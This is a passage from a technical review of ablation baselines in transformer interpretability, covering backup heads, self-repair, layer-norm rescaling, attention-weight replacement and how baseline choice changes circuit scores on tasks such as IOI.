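Comparing a head's direct and total effects works best for late heads that write the answer themselves. A head that only supplies information to other heads can have a large total effect even when its direct effect is near zero. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in early layers.

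### Backup heads on the IOI task

Wang and colleagues found compensation while checking whether their circuit was complete. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from the three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing the right name. They picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

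Replacing a head's output with its average over three-name prompts removes information about which name the head is writing, but keeps the information that it is writing a name. The backup heads still took over, so the constant signal that a name is being written cannot be enough to keep them inactive.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirm the result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using an ablation they describe as zeroing. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from an original 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Wang and colleagues found a change of 5% rather than 11%, but the intact scores (2.57 and 3.56) show that the experiments differed in more than their baselines, so the gap is weak evidence about the baselines' effect.

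Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head in the intact model, because both can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect of zero. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model alone.

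Two controls support the finding. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the ranking did no better than chance at finding the backups. When they removed the name movers but fixed the identified heads' outputs at their original values, performance dropped sharply, which is good evidence that those heads had been compensating.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers by resampling from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer.

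"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) describes examples in which a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier layer was ablated. This compensation is known as the Hydra effect. When layers in the middle of the network were ablated, the later components together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a direct loss of 2 would leave a total loss of 0.6.

Only part of the compensation came from later components taking over the missing layer's work. Late MLP blocks in the intact model tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lower it less when the attention layer that raised it is removed. The further into the network they ablated, the more of the compensation came from reduced erasure, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it did.

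Compensation does not require dropout, since the study found it in the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, because training with dropout favors models with spare heads. Dropout may still contribute to compensation in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a much larger disturbance than removing one head, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resampled individual heads in seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They used text from a general training corpus, with a million tokens for most models. For each head, they studied the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, and measured compensation as the direct effect minus the total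 drop in the correct token's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3.

In every model family, many heads in later layers showed compensation on average. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that ablation improved the prediction. Some of this variation may come from the baseline, because McGrath and colleagues found that individual resampled replacements differ considerably in their effects and need to be averaged.

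Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can usually still work when later components compensate for a removed head. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Results for borderline heads are less reliable, because a different amount of compensation could change whether they are included in a circuit.

Compensation can also fail completely. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studies heads in Llama-3.1-8B that fetch information from earlier in a text. As the researchers masked more of the heads in use at a given moment, other retrieval heads became active, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20. The activation of new heads after an ablation therefore does not show that they restore the behaviour.

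### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Some compensation needs no later head or MLP block at all. The rescaling that precedes each layer also happens once more before the model computes its logits. This step, called layer normalisation (a common variant is RMSNorm), divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually lowers the scale to some $S'$, which amplifies the rest. For a head whose output reaches only the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

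$$\Delta_b = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,D_b$$

where $\ell$ is the original logit of the right token, with logits centred so that they average zero. The direct effect $D_b$ uses the original scale.

The formula shows how a baseline can change the compensation without changing the direct effect. Let the original logit be 10, and suppose that zero and mean ablation both remove a direct contribution of 0.5. The head's average output adds some length to the stream but does nothing for this token's logit. Zero ablation removes that length as well, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.05. With mean ablation it is 1.02. Then

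$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = 0.05 \times 10 - 1.05 \times 0.5 = -0.025$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = 0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

The head looks twelve times as important under mean ablation as under zero ablation, only because of the rescaling. With a ratio of 1.06, zeroing the head would raise the correct token's logit. These ratios are realistic, since Rushing and Nanda report that ablating one last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by about 5%.

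They also compared the baselines on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again using the tokens with the largest direct effects. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes increased the correct token's logit even where the head had supported that token. This model runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no other component comes after the last layer's heads, and only the rescaling could have responded to the ablation.

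Of two last-layer heads examined in GPT-2 small, one showed more extreme rescaling under zero ablation than under the other two baselines, while the other showed about the same amount under all three.

It is unclear how much compensation generally comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%, but they got this figure by limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100% of the head's direct effect, and they warn against reading it as precise. Without those limits, the averages reached thousands of per cent. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to rescaling. The two figures are shares of different things, in different components and tasks, so the later one does not simply correct the earlier.

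Rescaling is an unlikely explanation for the IOI backups, because Gong and colleagues found that the backup signal became sharper when they froze the normalisation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives similar evidence for an image model that is only partly a transformer. Its controls disturbed the model by the same amount as an ablation but were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

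### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Reduced erasure can produce measured compensation without any mechanism for repairing damage. If an early head adds 2 to a logit and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 1.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then drops by 0.6 instead of 2, so the measured compensation is 1.4.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general case. They studied four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values and measured how the contribution of later components changed. For a neuron with activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its opposite, they place any baseline value $b$ on a scale:

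$$\lambda(b) = \frac{2(m - b)}{a' - a} \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

$\lambda$ is 1 at the real value, −1 at the opposite statement's value, and 0 at the midpoint, which favours neither answer. The contributions of later components were close to linear in $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. Of 81 later components (mostly neurons and similar small units), 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 pushed against the neuron's signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions in between fairly well. The contribution of a component that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen.

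On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three may be true backups of the kind Gong and colleagues describe.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found, without ablation, that each layer's contribution to the residual stream partly opposes the previous layer's in five of seven model families. Further experiments showed that the next layer corrects stronger contributions more strongly. Ablating one layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this pattern cannot explain the IOI backup heads.

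### Does compensation vary with the baseline?

The choice of baseline affects compensation through rescaling, at least in the few last-layer heads that Rushing and Nanda compared. There is little evidence on whether it also affects compensation by later heads and MLP blocks. Most studies use one baseline throughout, so the claim that their results depend on that choice rests mainly on argument.

Ahmad and colleagues make the best of these arguments. Their scale treats the common baselines as different strengths of the same intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Replacing the activation with the mean, 2, gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -2$ on the true statement, which goes past the value for "false", and $\lambda = 2$ on the false statement, which doubles the signal that the ablation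 was supposed to remove. Later components would respond in opposite directions on the two statements, and averaging over both could hide this. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where zero and mean ablation fall on the scale for real prompts, but they only predicted where resampling falls.

Removing a different amount of signal does not by itself produce the responses of 1.2 and 0.3 in the invented example. If the direct loss and the response both grow in proportion to the signal removed, compensation stays a fixed share of the loss. A baseline that removed half the signal would cause a direct loss of 1 and a response of 0.6, which is still 60%. To get different responses to the same direct loss, the baselines must differ in something besides the answer, such as the length of the vector or other information that later heads use.

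Later heads seem to be sensitive to how an earlier head's output is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares fully ablating a group of retrieval heads with removing their output only from what selected later heads receive directly. Backup heads increased their contribution after the full ablation but barely changed after the narrower cut. Heads that suppress copying increased their contribution after the narrower cut, the opposite of what a single mechanism would predict. The experiment varies where the output is removed but does not vary the value that replaces it.

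An experimenter could use the IOI name movers to test whether compensation contributes to the disagreement between baselines. They would replace the heads' outputs with zeros, the three-name average and resampled outputs in turn, on the same prompts, with the normalisation free and then frozen. Each time, they would record the direct loss and each backup head's response. If the responses differ for the same direct loss, part of the disagreement comes from compensation.

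## Replacing attention weights instead of head outputs

To test a claim about where a head attends, an experimenter keeps the value vectors and replaces the attention weights that combine them with a baseline set of weights. Ablating the head's whole output cannot test such a claim. For example, replacing a name mover's output can show that the model depends on what the head writes, but not that the head has to attend to the remaining name to write it.

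### Baselines for attention weights

At one position, let $A_j$ be the head's weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ that token's value vector, so the head output is $r = \sum_j A_j v_j$. There are three ways to remove the attention to a single token $c$:

- Deletion without renormalising sets $A_c$ to zero and leaves the other weights as they were. Setting the value vector $v_c$ to zero has the same effect.
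- Deletion with renormalising also divides the other weights by $1 - A_c$, so that they add up to one again.
- Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, sets the query-key score for $c$ to minus infinity before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights.

Other baselines replace the whole attention pattern. Permuted weights are the real weights assigned to the tokens in a random order, uniform weights give every token the same weight, and an averaged pattern is the head's mean attention over many inputs.

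Blocking and deletion with renormalising are the same operation, as *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in an appendix. With $s_j$ for the score of token $j$, the blocked token contributes $e^{-\infty} = 0$, and every other token gets

$$A'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \neq c} e^{s_m}} = \frac{A_j}{1 - A_c}$$

Suppose a head has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens with scalar values 1, 0 and −1. Its output is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with 5 added to every value.

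| Baseline | Weights | Output, values 1, 0, −1 | Output, values 6, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real weights) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| First weight deleted, not renormalised | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| First weight deleted, renormalised | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | −0.33 | 4.67 |
| Permuted (one draw) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 5 |
| Averaged pattern (invented) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

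### What renormalising changes

Adding 5 to every value makes no difference to the size of the effect, except for deletion without renormalising, where the drop grows from 0.7 to 4.2. Under that baseline the weights no longer add up to one, so the head loses part of whatever all the tokens have in common. The two kinds of deletion change the output by

$$\Delta r_{\text{plain}} = -A_c v_c \qquad \Delta r_{\text{renorm}} = \frac{A_c}{1 - A_c}\,(r - v_c)$$

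Deleting a token's attention weight without renormalising the others measures the token's total contribution. Deleting it and renormalising measures how far the token's value $v_c$ is from the head's output, and is equivalent to replacing $v_c$ with the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Choosing between them therefore resembles choosing between zero and mean ablation of a head output, except that the average is over the other tokens in the same text.

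Renormalising the remaining weights after deleting one can also determine whether the prediction flips. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a token with value 1 and splits the other 0.3 between two tokens with value 0.5, and the model answers "yes" whenever the head's output is above 0.4. The original output is 0.85. Deleting the first weight without renormalising lowers the output to 0.15, which flips the answer. With renormalising, the output is 0.5 and the answer is still "yes".

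When all the value vectors are equal, every set of weights that adds up to one gives the same output. So permuting the weights, making them uniform or blocking one token has no effect, however much the model depends on the head.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Three papers from 2019 tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and disagreed partly because they used different baselines. Their models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer then averages the hidden states, which serve as the value vectors.

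Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each input. For many inputs, the median change in the output was small even where one word had received a large weight. They then searched, for each input, for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in text classification (0.05 in question answering). In a negative film review, the model had attended strongly to "waste", but the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights produce the prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

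Shuffling the weights did change the output a great deal when a classifier concluded from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease. Attention also agreed better with other measures of word importance in simple models that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found.

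*Is Attention Interpretable?* deleted attention weights and renormalised the rest, because deletion alone would shrink the document's representation towards zero in a way that never happens in training. This is also the usual objection to zero ablation. Deleting the largest weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, but it rarely changed the model's decision.

The paper then deleted weights one at a time until the decision changed, starting either with the largest weights or with those to which the decision was most sensitive, as measured by its gradient. In every model with an encoder (a component that mixes information between words), the gradient order changed the decision with fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well or better. Renormalising would leave all the weight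 on the last remaining token, so the paper inserted a zero vector to delete that token's weight.

The results with and without encoders suggest that attention weights can matter so little because a recurrent network can spread the evidence for a decision over many hidden states. If all of those states carry the evidence, changing the weights among them has little effect on the decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search had too much freedom in choosing weights. A two-class classifier reduces every hidden state to one number, and the average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights will give the same output. The three-token example gives an output of 0.6 only when the first weight is between 0.6 and 0.8, but 179 tokens allow far more variation in the weights. They also argued that the component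 that produces the weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so the model could not have produced weights chosen by hand for one input.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. In one, they trained a variant of each classifier with its attention frozen at uniform weights. This lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a task that does not need it. In another test, they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention varies between runs. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

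For a further test, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though the patterns differed less from the originals than those found one input at a time. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context, and compared the F1 scores:

| Task | Full model, learned weights | Full model, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, weights from full model | Simple model, weights from imitator |
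|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment (sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every task except anemia, the original weights helped the simple model far more than the imitator's weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that learned attention captures something real about which words matter. They also accepted that alternative attention patterns exist on some tasks, and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation of a prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that the imitation method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from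 another.

Li and Janson's requirements for a baseline help to separate these results. A replacement should not carry information about the particular text, but weights that a search fits to each input do, because the search selects them to preserve the model's prediction. Their small effect shows that other attention patterns can preserve the prediction, but not that the model could do without choosing where to attend. Permuted weights come closer to meeting the requirement because their order is random, and they are the stronger part of Jain and Wallace's evidence. The uniform variant also changes the rest of the model, because the other parts learned to work with uniform weights. Its good scores show that a model can do a task without selective attention, but they are little evidence of how the original model does it.

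### Constant patterns in transformers

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in transformers in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced each head's attention weights with a fixed pattern for all inputs, made by averaging the weight between each pair of positions over a set of unlabelled texts. They tested six versions of BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, none of which generates text word by word. They kept the models frozen and trained a small classifier on top of each one to perform the task.

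With constant patterns in every head, scores on six tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the original models. Replacing half of the heads' patterns usually cost little or nothing. For the smaller RoBERTa model, Hassid and colleagues also tried other constants, including zeros, which remove the heads' outputs altogether:

| Task | Real attention | Averaged pattern | Each token attends only to itself | All weights zero |
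|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Someone who saw only the averaged patterns would conclude that attention hardly matters for finding names, while someone who saw only the zeros would conclude that it matters a great deal. Both are right about different things. With a constant pattern $C$, the output at position $i$ is

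$$r_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, v_j(x)$$

When a head's attention weights are replaced with their average, its value vectors still come from the text $x$. If a head always puts all its weight on the previous token, its average pattern equals its real pattern, so the replacement changes nothing. But the head's output carries information about the previous token, which differs from text to text. Replacing the whole output with zeros or an average output destroys this information.

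Many heads in these models are close to this case. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. Replacing a head's attention with a constant pattern therefore tests whether the model needs the head's attention to vary with the text, which is a narrower question than whether it needs the head.

Several features of the experiment limit what the 8% figure shows. The classifier on top was trained separately for each version, so it could adapt to the changed model. The score on grammatical acceptability fell by a third. Performance also fell more when the models predicted missing words, the task they were originally trained on, which Hassid and colleagues attribute to the models' specialisation in that task. Models that started out better lost more, so the result may not carry over to much stronger ones. On the other hand, constant patterns fitted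 to the task raised the inference score from 0.69 to 0.72, so the average is not the best possible constant.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared several attention patterns in a trained transformer that controls a robot by planning 50 actions at a time. They changed how the planned actions attend to each other in all 18 layers, without retraining the model. With a pattern that depended only on the distance between two actions, averaged over other tasks, the robot's success rate was 42.7%, against 38.7% for the original model. Uniform weights cut it to 4.0%, and so did weights reassigned to other actions. Since uniform weights did so much damage without retraining, Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform variants probably lost little performance largely because they were trained with those weights. On two further tasks, the averaged pattern also did harm,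 lowering the number of successes in 50 attempts from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21.

### Attention blocking in current models

Studies of current models mostly use blocking to find which connections carry information. *Back to the Question* (2026), which traces how irrelevant images mislead a model that reads both images and text, sets chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity within a band of layers. The softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining connections, so their weights rise, although the paper describes these connections as unchanged. An effect can come from that increase as well as from the missing information.

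The larger the blocked weight, the more the other weights rise. Blocking a token that has 5% of the attention multiplies the other weights by about 1.05. If a resting head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, blocking that token multiplies the other weights by 20 and turns a nearly inactive head into an active one. An experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the view that heads rest on one token because attention weights must sum to one. A small softmax model was trained to respond only to a trigger. At all other positions, it put nearly all its attention on the first position. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, the model did the task about as well but put almost no attention on the first position.

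*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection at a time in windows of four layers, for example from the marker of an answer option to the option's description. Because blocking changes the model's computation, it requires control runs that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. These controls detect general damage, but they would detect the effect of renormalising only if the control connections held about as much attention as the ones under test.

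*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits attention knockout to a 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues and chooses a baseline meant to disturb the model less. This baseline lets a token attend only to itself and to the first token, where heads tend to attend by default. The head can no longer bring in information from elsewhere, but it stays near a state common in normal operation. In six open language models, the last token of a prompt already gave these two positions between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention on average.

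They used this on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where models often give the answer that would be right without "not". Restricting attention in every layer from some point onwards raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. Skipping the later layers entirely, which amounts to zeroing their outputs, gave 53.6%, and the restriction also did better than skipping in the other five models. The comparison does not isolate the baseline, because skipping a layer also removes its MLP block, and both figures come from whichever starting layer worked best.

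Zheng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for the marker that opens the robot model's input. They either blocked attention to it, which renormalises the other weights, or set its value vector to zero, which does not. Over 15 starting situations, the planned actions moved by a median of 0.036 after blocking and 0.238 after zeroing. This is surprising at first, because the marker attracts much of the attention but has a short value vector, so zeroing should have changed little and renormalising a lot. Inserting the marker's value from a different situation moved the actions by only 0.003. The vector therefore seems to work as a constant that the rest of the model depends on, much like the constant average output of a head. Zeroing changed the actions more than blocking but also improved performance more, raising the number of successes in 250 attempts from 107 to 140, compared with 116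 for blocking. Zheng and colleagues do not settle why, and they claim the gain only for this version of the model.

In text models, renormalising also affects how many tokens a model seems to use. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested nine language models with up to 24 billion parameters. At every head and position, they kept only the $N$ largest weights and looked for the smallest $N$ that held the loss close to its original level. Keeping the largest weights worked much better than keeping random ones, so attention weights in these models carry some information about which tokens matter. In their main experiments, they did not renormalise the remaining weights. Doing so could substantially reduce the number of tokens required.

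This can happen, for example, when every token has the same value vector $v$. Keeping weights that add up to 0.6 then gives an output of $0.6v$ without renormalising, and a head with evenly spread attention needs to keep 95% of its tokens to come within 5% of $v$. With renormalising, a single token is enough. But renormalising can also move the output further from the original. In the example with values 1, 0 and −1, the original output is 0.6, and keeping only the largest weight gives 0.7 without renormalising and 1 with it.

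## Whether the ablation defines the task a circuit performs

To test whether the IOI circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the outputs of 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at every token position. They also replace the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. Much of the input to the circuit's heads then comes from the baseline. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, because a circuit has to supply whatever the ablation removes.

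### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. If $\ell_C$ is the isolated circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $\ell_M$ is the full model's, the score is

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_C]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell_M]} \times 100\%$$

A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. A negative score means it favours the wrong name.

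The published 87% depends on several choices of method, which Miller and colleagues varied on the same circuit:

- Taking the replacement from single three-name prompts instead of an average lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated connections between heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.
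- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions respected, the median was well over 100%.

The result above 100% is the hardest to reconcile with the published circuit, since a circuit that scores 150% is as far from the full model as one that scores 50%. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating all other connections tests their hypothesis most directly. Ablating whole heads is a more lenient test because it leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Removing these extra connections raised the logit difference, so together they must have been lowering it in the isolated circuit.

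The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the score by the formula above is 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the IOI prompts, averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than Wang and colleagues' method. The percentage is unstable when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

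Even with the method fixed, the circuit matched the model much less well on individual prompts than on average. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Prompts that mention the repeated name first, like the one about Mary and John, scored consistently higher than those that mention it second. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit overshoots with others on which it falls short. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average.

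Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023. The circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested it by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. They suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak would have had less confidence in the circuit if they had resampled connections, and perhaps more if they had mean-ablated them.

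Some of these choices have a right answer. A hypothesis about connections requires ablating connections, and a hypothesis that specifies token positions requires an ablation that distinguishes between positions. Miller and colleagues recommend both, but they find no clearly correct choice between mean ablation and resampling. They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with a different method. The IOI scores alone do not show this, because they were all measured on the same circuit.

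### A circuit that fell to zero

The largest drop came from a circuit for sports facts in the language model Pythia 2.8B. Each prompt states that Tiger Woods plays golf, and the model must then name the sport of another player, such as Phil Simms. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the right sport has the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball. For resampling, Miller and colleagues paired each prompt with one about a player of a different sport, so the baseline is counterfactual ablation in Li and Janson's terms.

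The circuit scored 0% under this baseline, far below its score under mean ablation. Random guessing would score 33%, and the model scored about the same when mean ablation replaced all its activations. When resampling replaced them all instead, the model scored 0%, because the replacement always carried evidence for a wrong sport.

A small calculation shows how one circuit can pass under one baseline and fail completely under the other. Suppose the full model adds evidence $S$ to the logit of the right sport, and the circuit supplies a share $f$ of it. The mean of the other components favours no sport, so under mean ablation the right sport leads by

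$$fS$$

Under resampling, the other components add $(1-f)S$ to a wrong sport, and the right sport's lead over that sport is

$$fS - (1-f)S = (2f-1)S$$

A circuit with 40% of the evidence would answer every prompt correctly under mean ablation but none under resampling, where it would need more than half of the evidence. In this example, mean ablation tests whether the circuit contains a usable signal, while resampling tests whether that signal can outweigh the rest of the model.

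As Miller and colleagues say, their 0% result does not refute the hypothesis of the study that described the circuit. In that study, Neel Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate where the model recalls a player's sport, not to find every component that carries the fact to the output. Ablating only the circuit destroyed performance under both baselines, which supports the claim about location.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

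In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so a change in score could mean that either the circuit or the test is wrong. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using the compiled transformer mentioned earlier. The tool Tracr generated the model's weights from a short program, so people know what every part does.

At each character, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x. For the text y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one head each, but it does not use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP block. The first layer's MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0. The second layer's head then averages these marks over all characters up to and including the current one.

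The head receives the marks through a connection from the MLP block. To pick out the characters before the current one, it also needs their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

Suppose that zeroing the position connection makes the head attend equally to all five characters. It would then output 0.4 everywhere, which is right only at the last position. The mean squared error is

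$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.067^2 + 0.1^2 + 0^2}{5} \approx 0.037$$

The position connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation. Resampling could replace its value with the one from the text z, w, w, y, x. The positions are the same in both texts, so the outputs stay correct and the error is zero. Resampling the marks instead would produce 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, which are the correct answers for the other text. So the connection that carries the marks belongs to the circuit under either baseline, but the position connection belongs to it only under zero ablation.

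Mean ablation could give either result for the position connection:

| Baseline | Position connection | Connection carrying the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Necessary | Necessary |
| Mean over all texts and positions | Necessary | Necessary |
| Separate mean for each position | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Resample, with positions aligned | Not necessary | Necessary |

A single mean for all positions would give every character the same position information, so the head could not tell earlier characters from later ones. A separate mean for each position would preserve this information exactly. Resampling preserves it only if each character's replacement comes from the same position in the other text. The circuit therefore depends on what the replacement shares with the original, as well as on the type of baseline.

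This ambiguity had already affected a comparison by Conmy and colleagues (2023), who used the compiled model to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. One of them, ACDC, ablates each connection in turn and discards it if the output barely changes. They checked the results against the connections that the model needs under zero ablation, but all three algorithms used or approximated resampling. The algorithms appeared to make mistakes partly because they left out a connection that resampling cannot detect.

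Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to score connections instead of whole components. All three algorithms then perfectly recovered the circuit of connections needed under resampling. This is stronger evidence than the IOI scores, because the answer changes while the model and the prompts stay the same. Judging a new search method by its overlap with a published circuit is therefore risky unless both use the same baseline.

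Even someone who knows every weight of the compiled model still has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task or part of its setting.

### One best measure or many questions

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next should use zero ablation. A researcher who takes that context as given and wants to know how the model selects the right name should use mean ablation. The two circuits can differ without either being wrong, because the researchers are asking different questions.

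Li and Janson hold that there is one best measure of a component's importance, the effect of replacing its output with the constant that does the least harm. Much of the apparent contradiction with the view that the ablation defines the task disappears once the set of texts is fixed, because their measure depends on that set. They could include the mechanism for names by adding texts in which something other than a name comes next.

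In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' results, a reader raised the related objection that a mean over ordinary web text should reveal the name mechanism just as well as zeros do. If so, the two IOI questions differ in their reference distribution, and researchers could use a mean to answer either one. The compiled model supports this view, because whether its position connection matters depends on whether the replacement preserves the positions.

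Zero ablation is also an imprecise way to find out what produces a behaviour from nothing. The ablated model still has its weights, its unablated parts and the later layers' learned reliance on certain average inputs. To work under zero ablation, a circuit therefore has to include every head that supplies a needed constant, which may be what the researcher wants. But it may also have to include heads that only keep later layers from malfunctioning on activations that never occurred in training.

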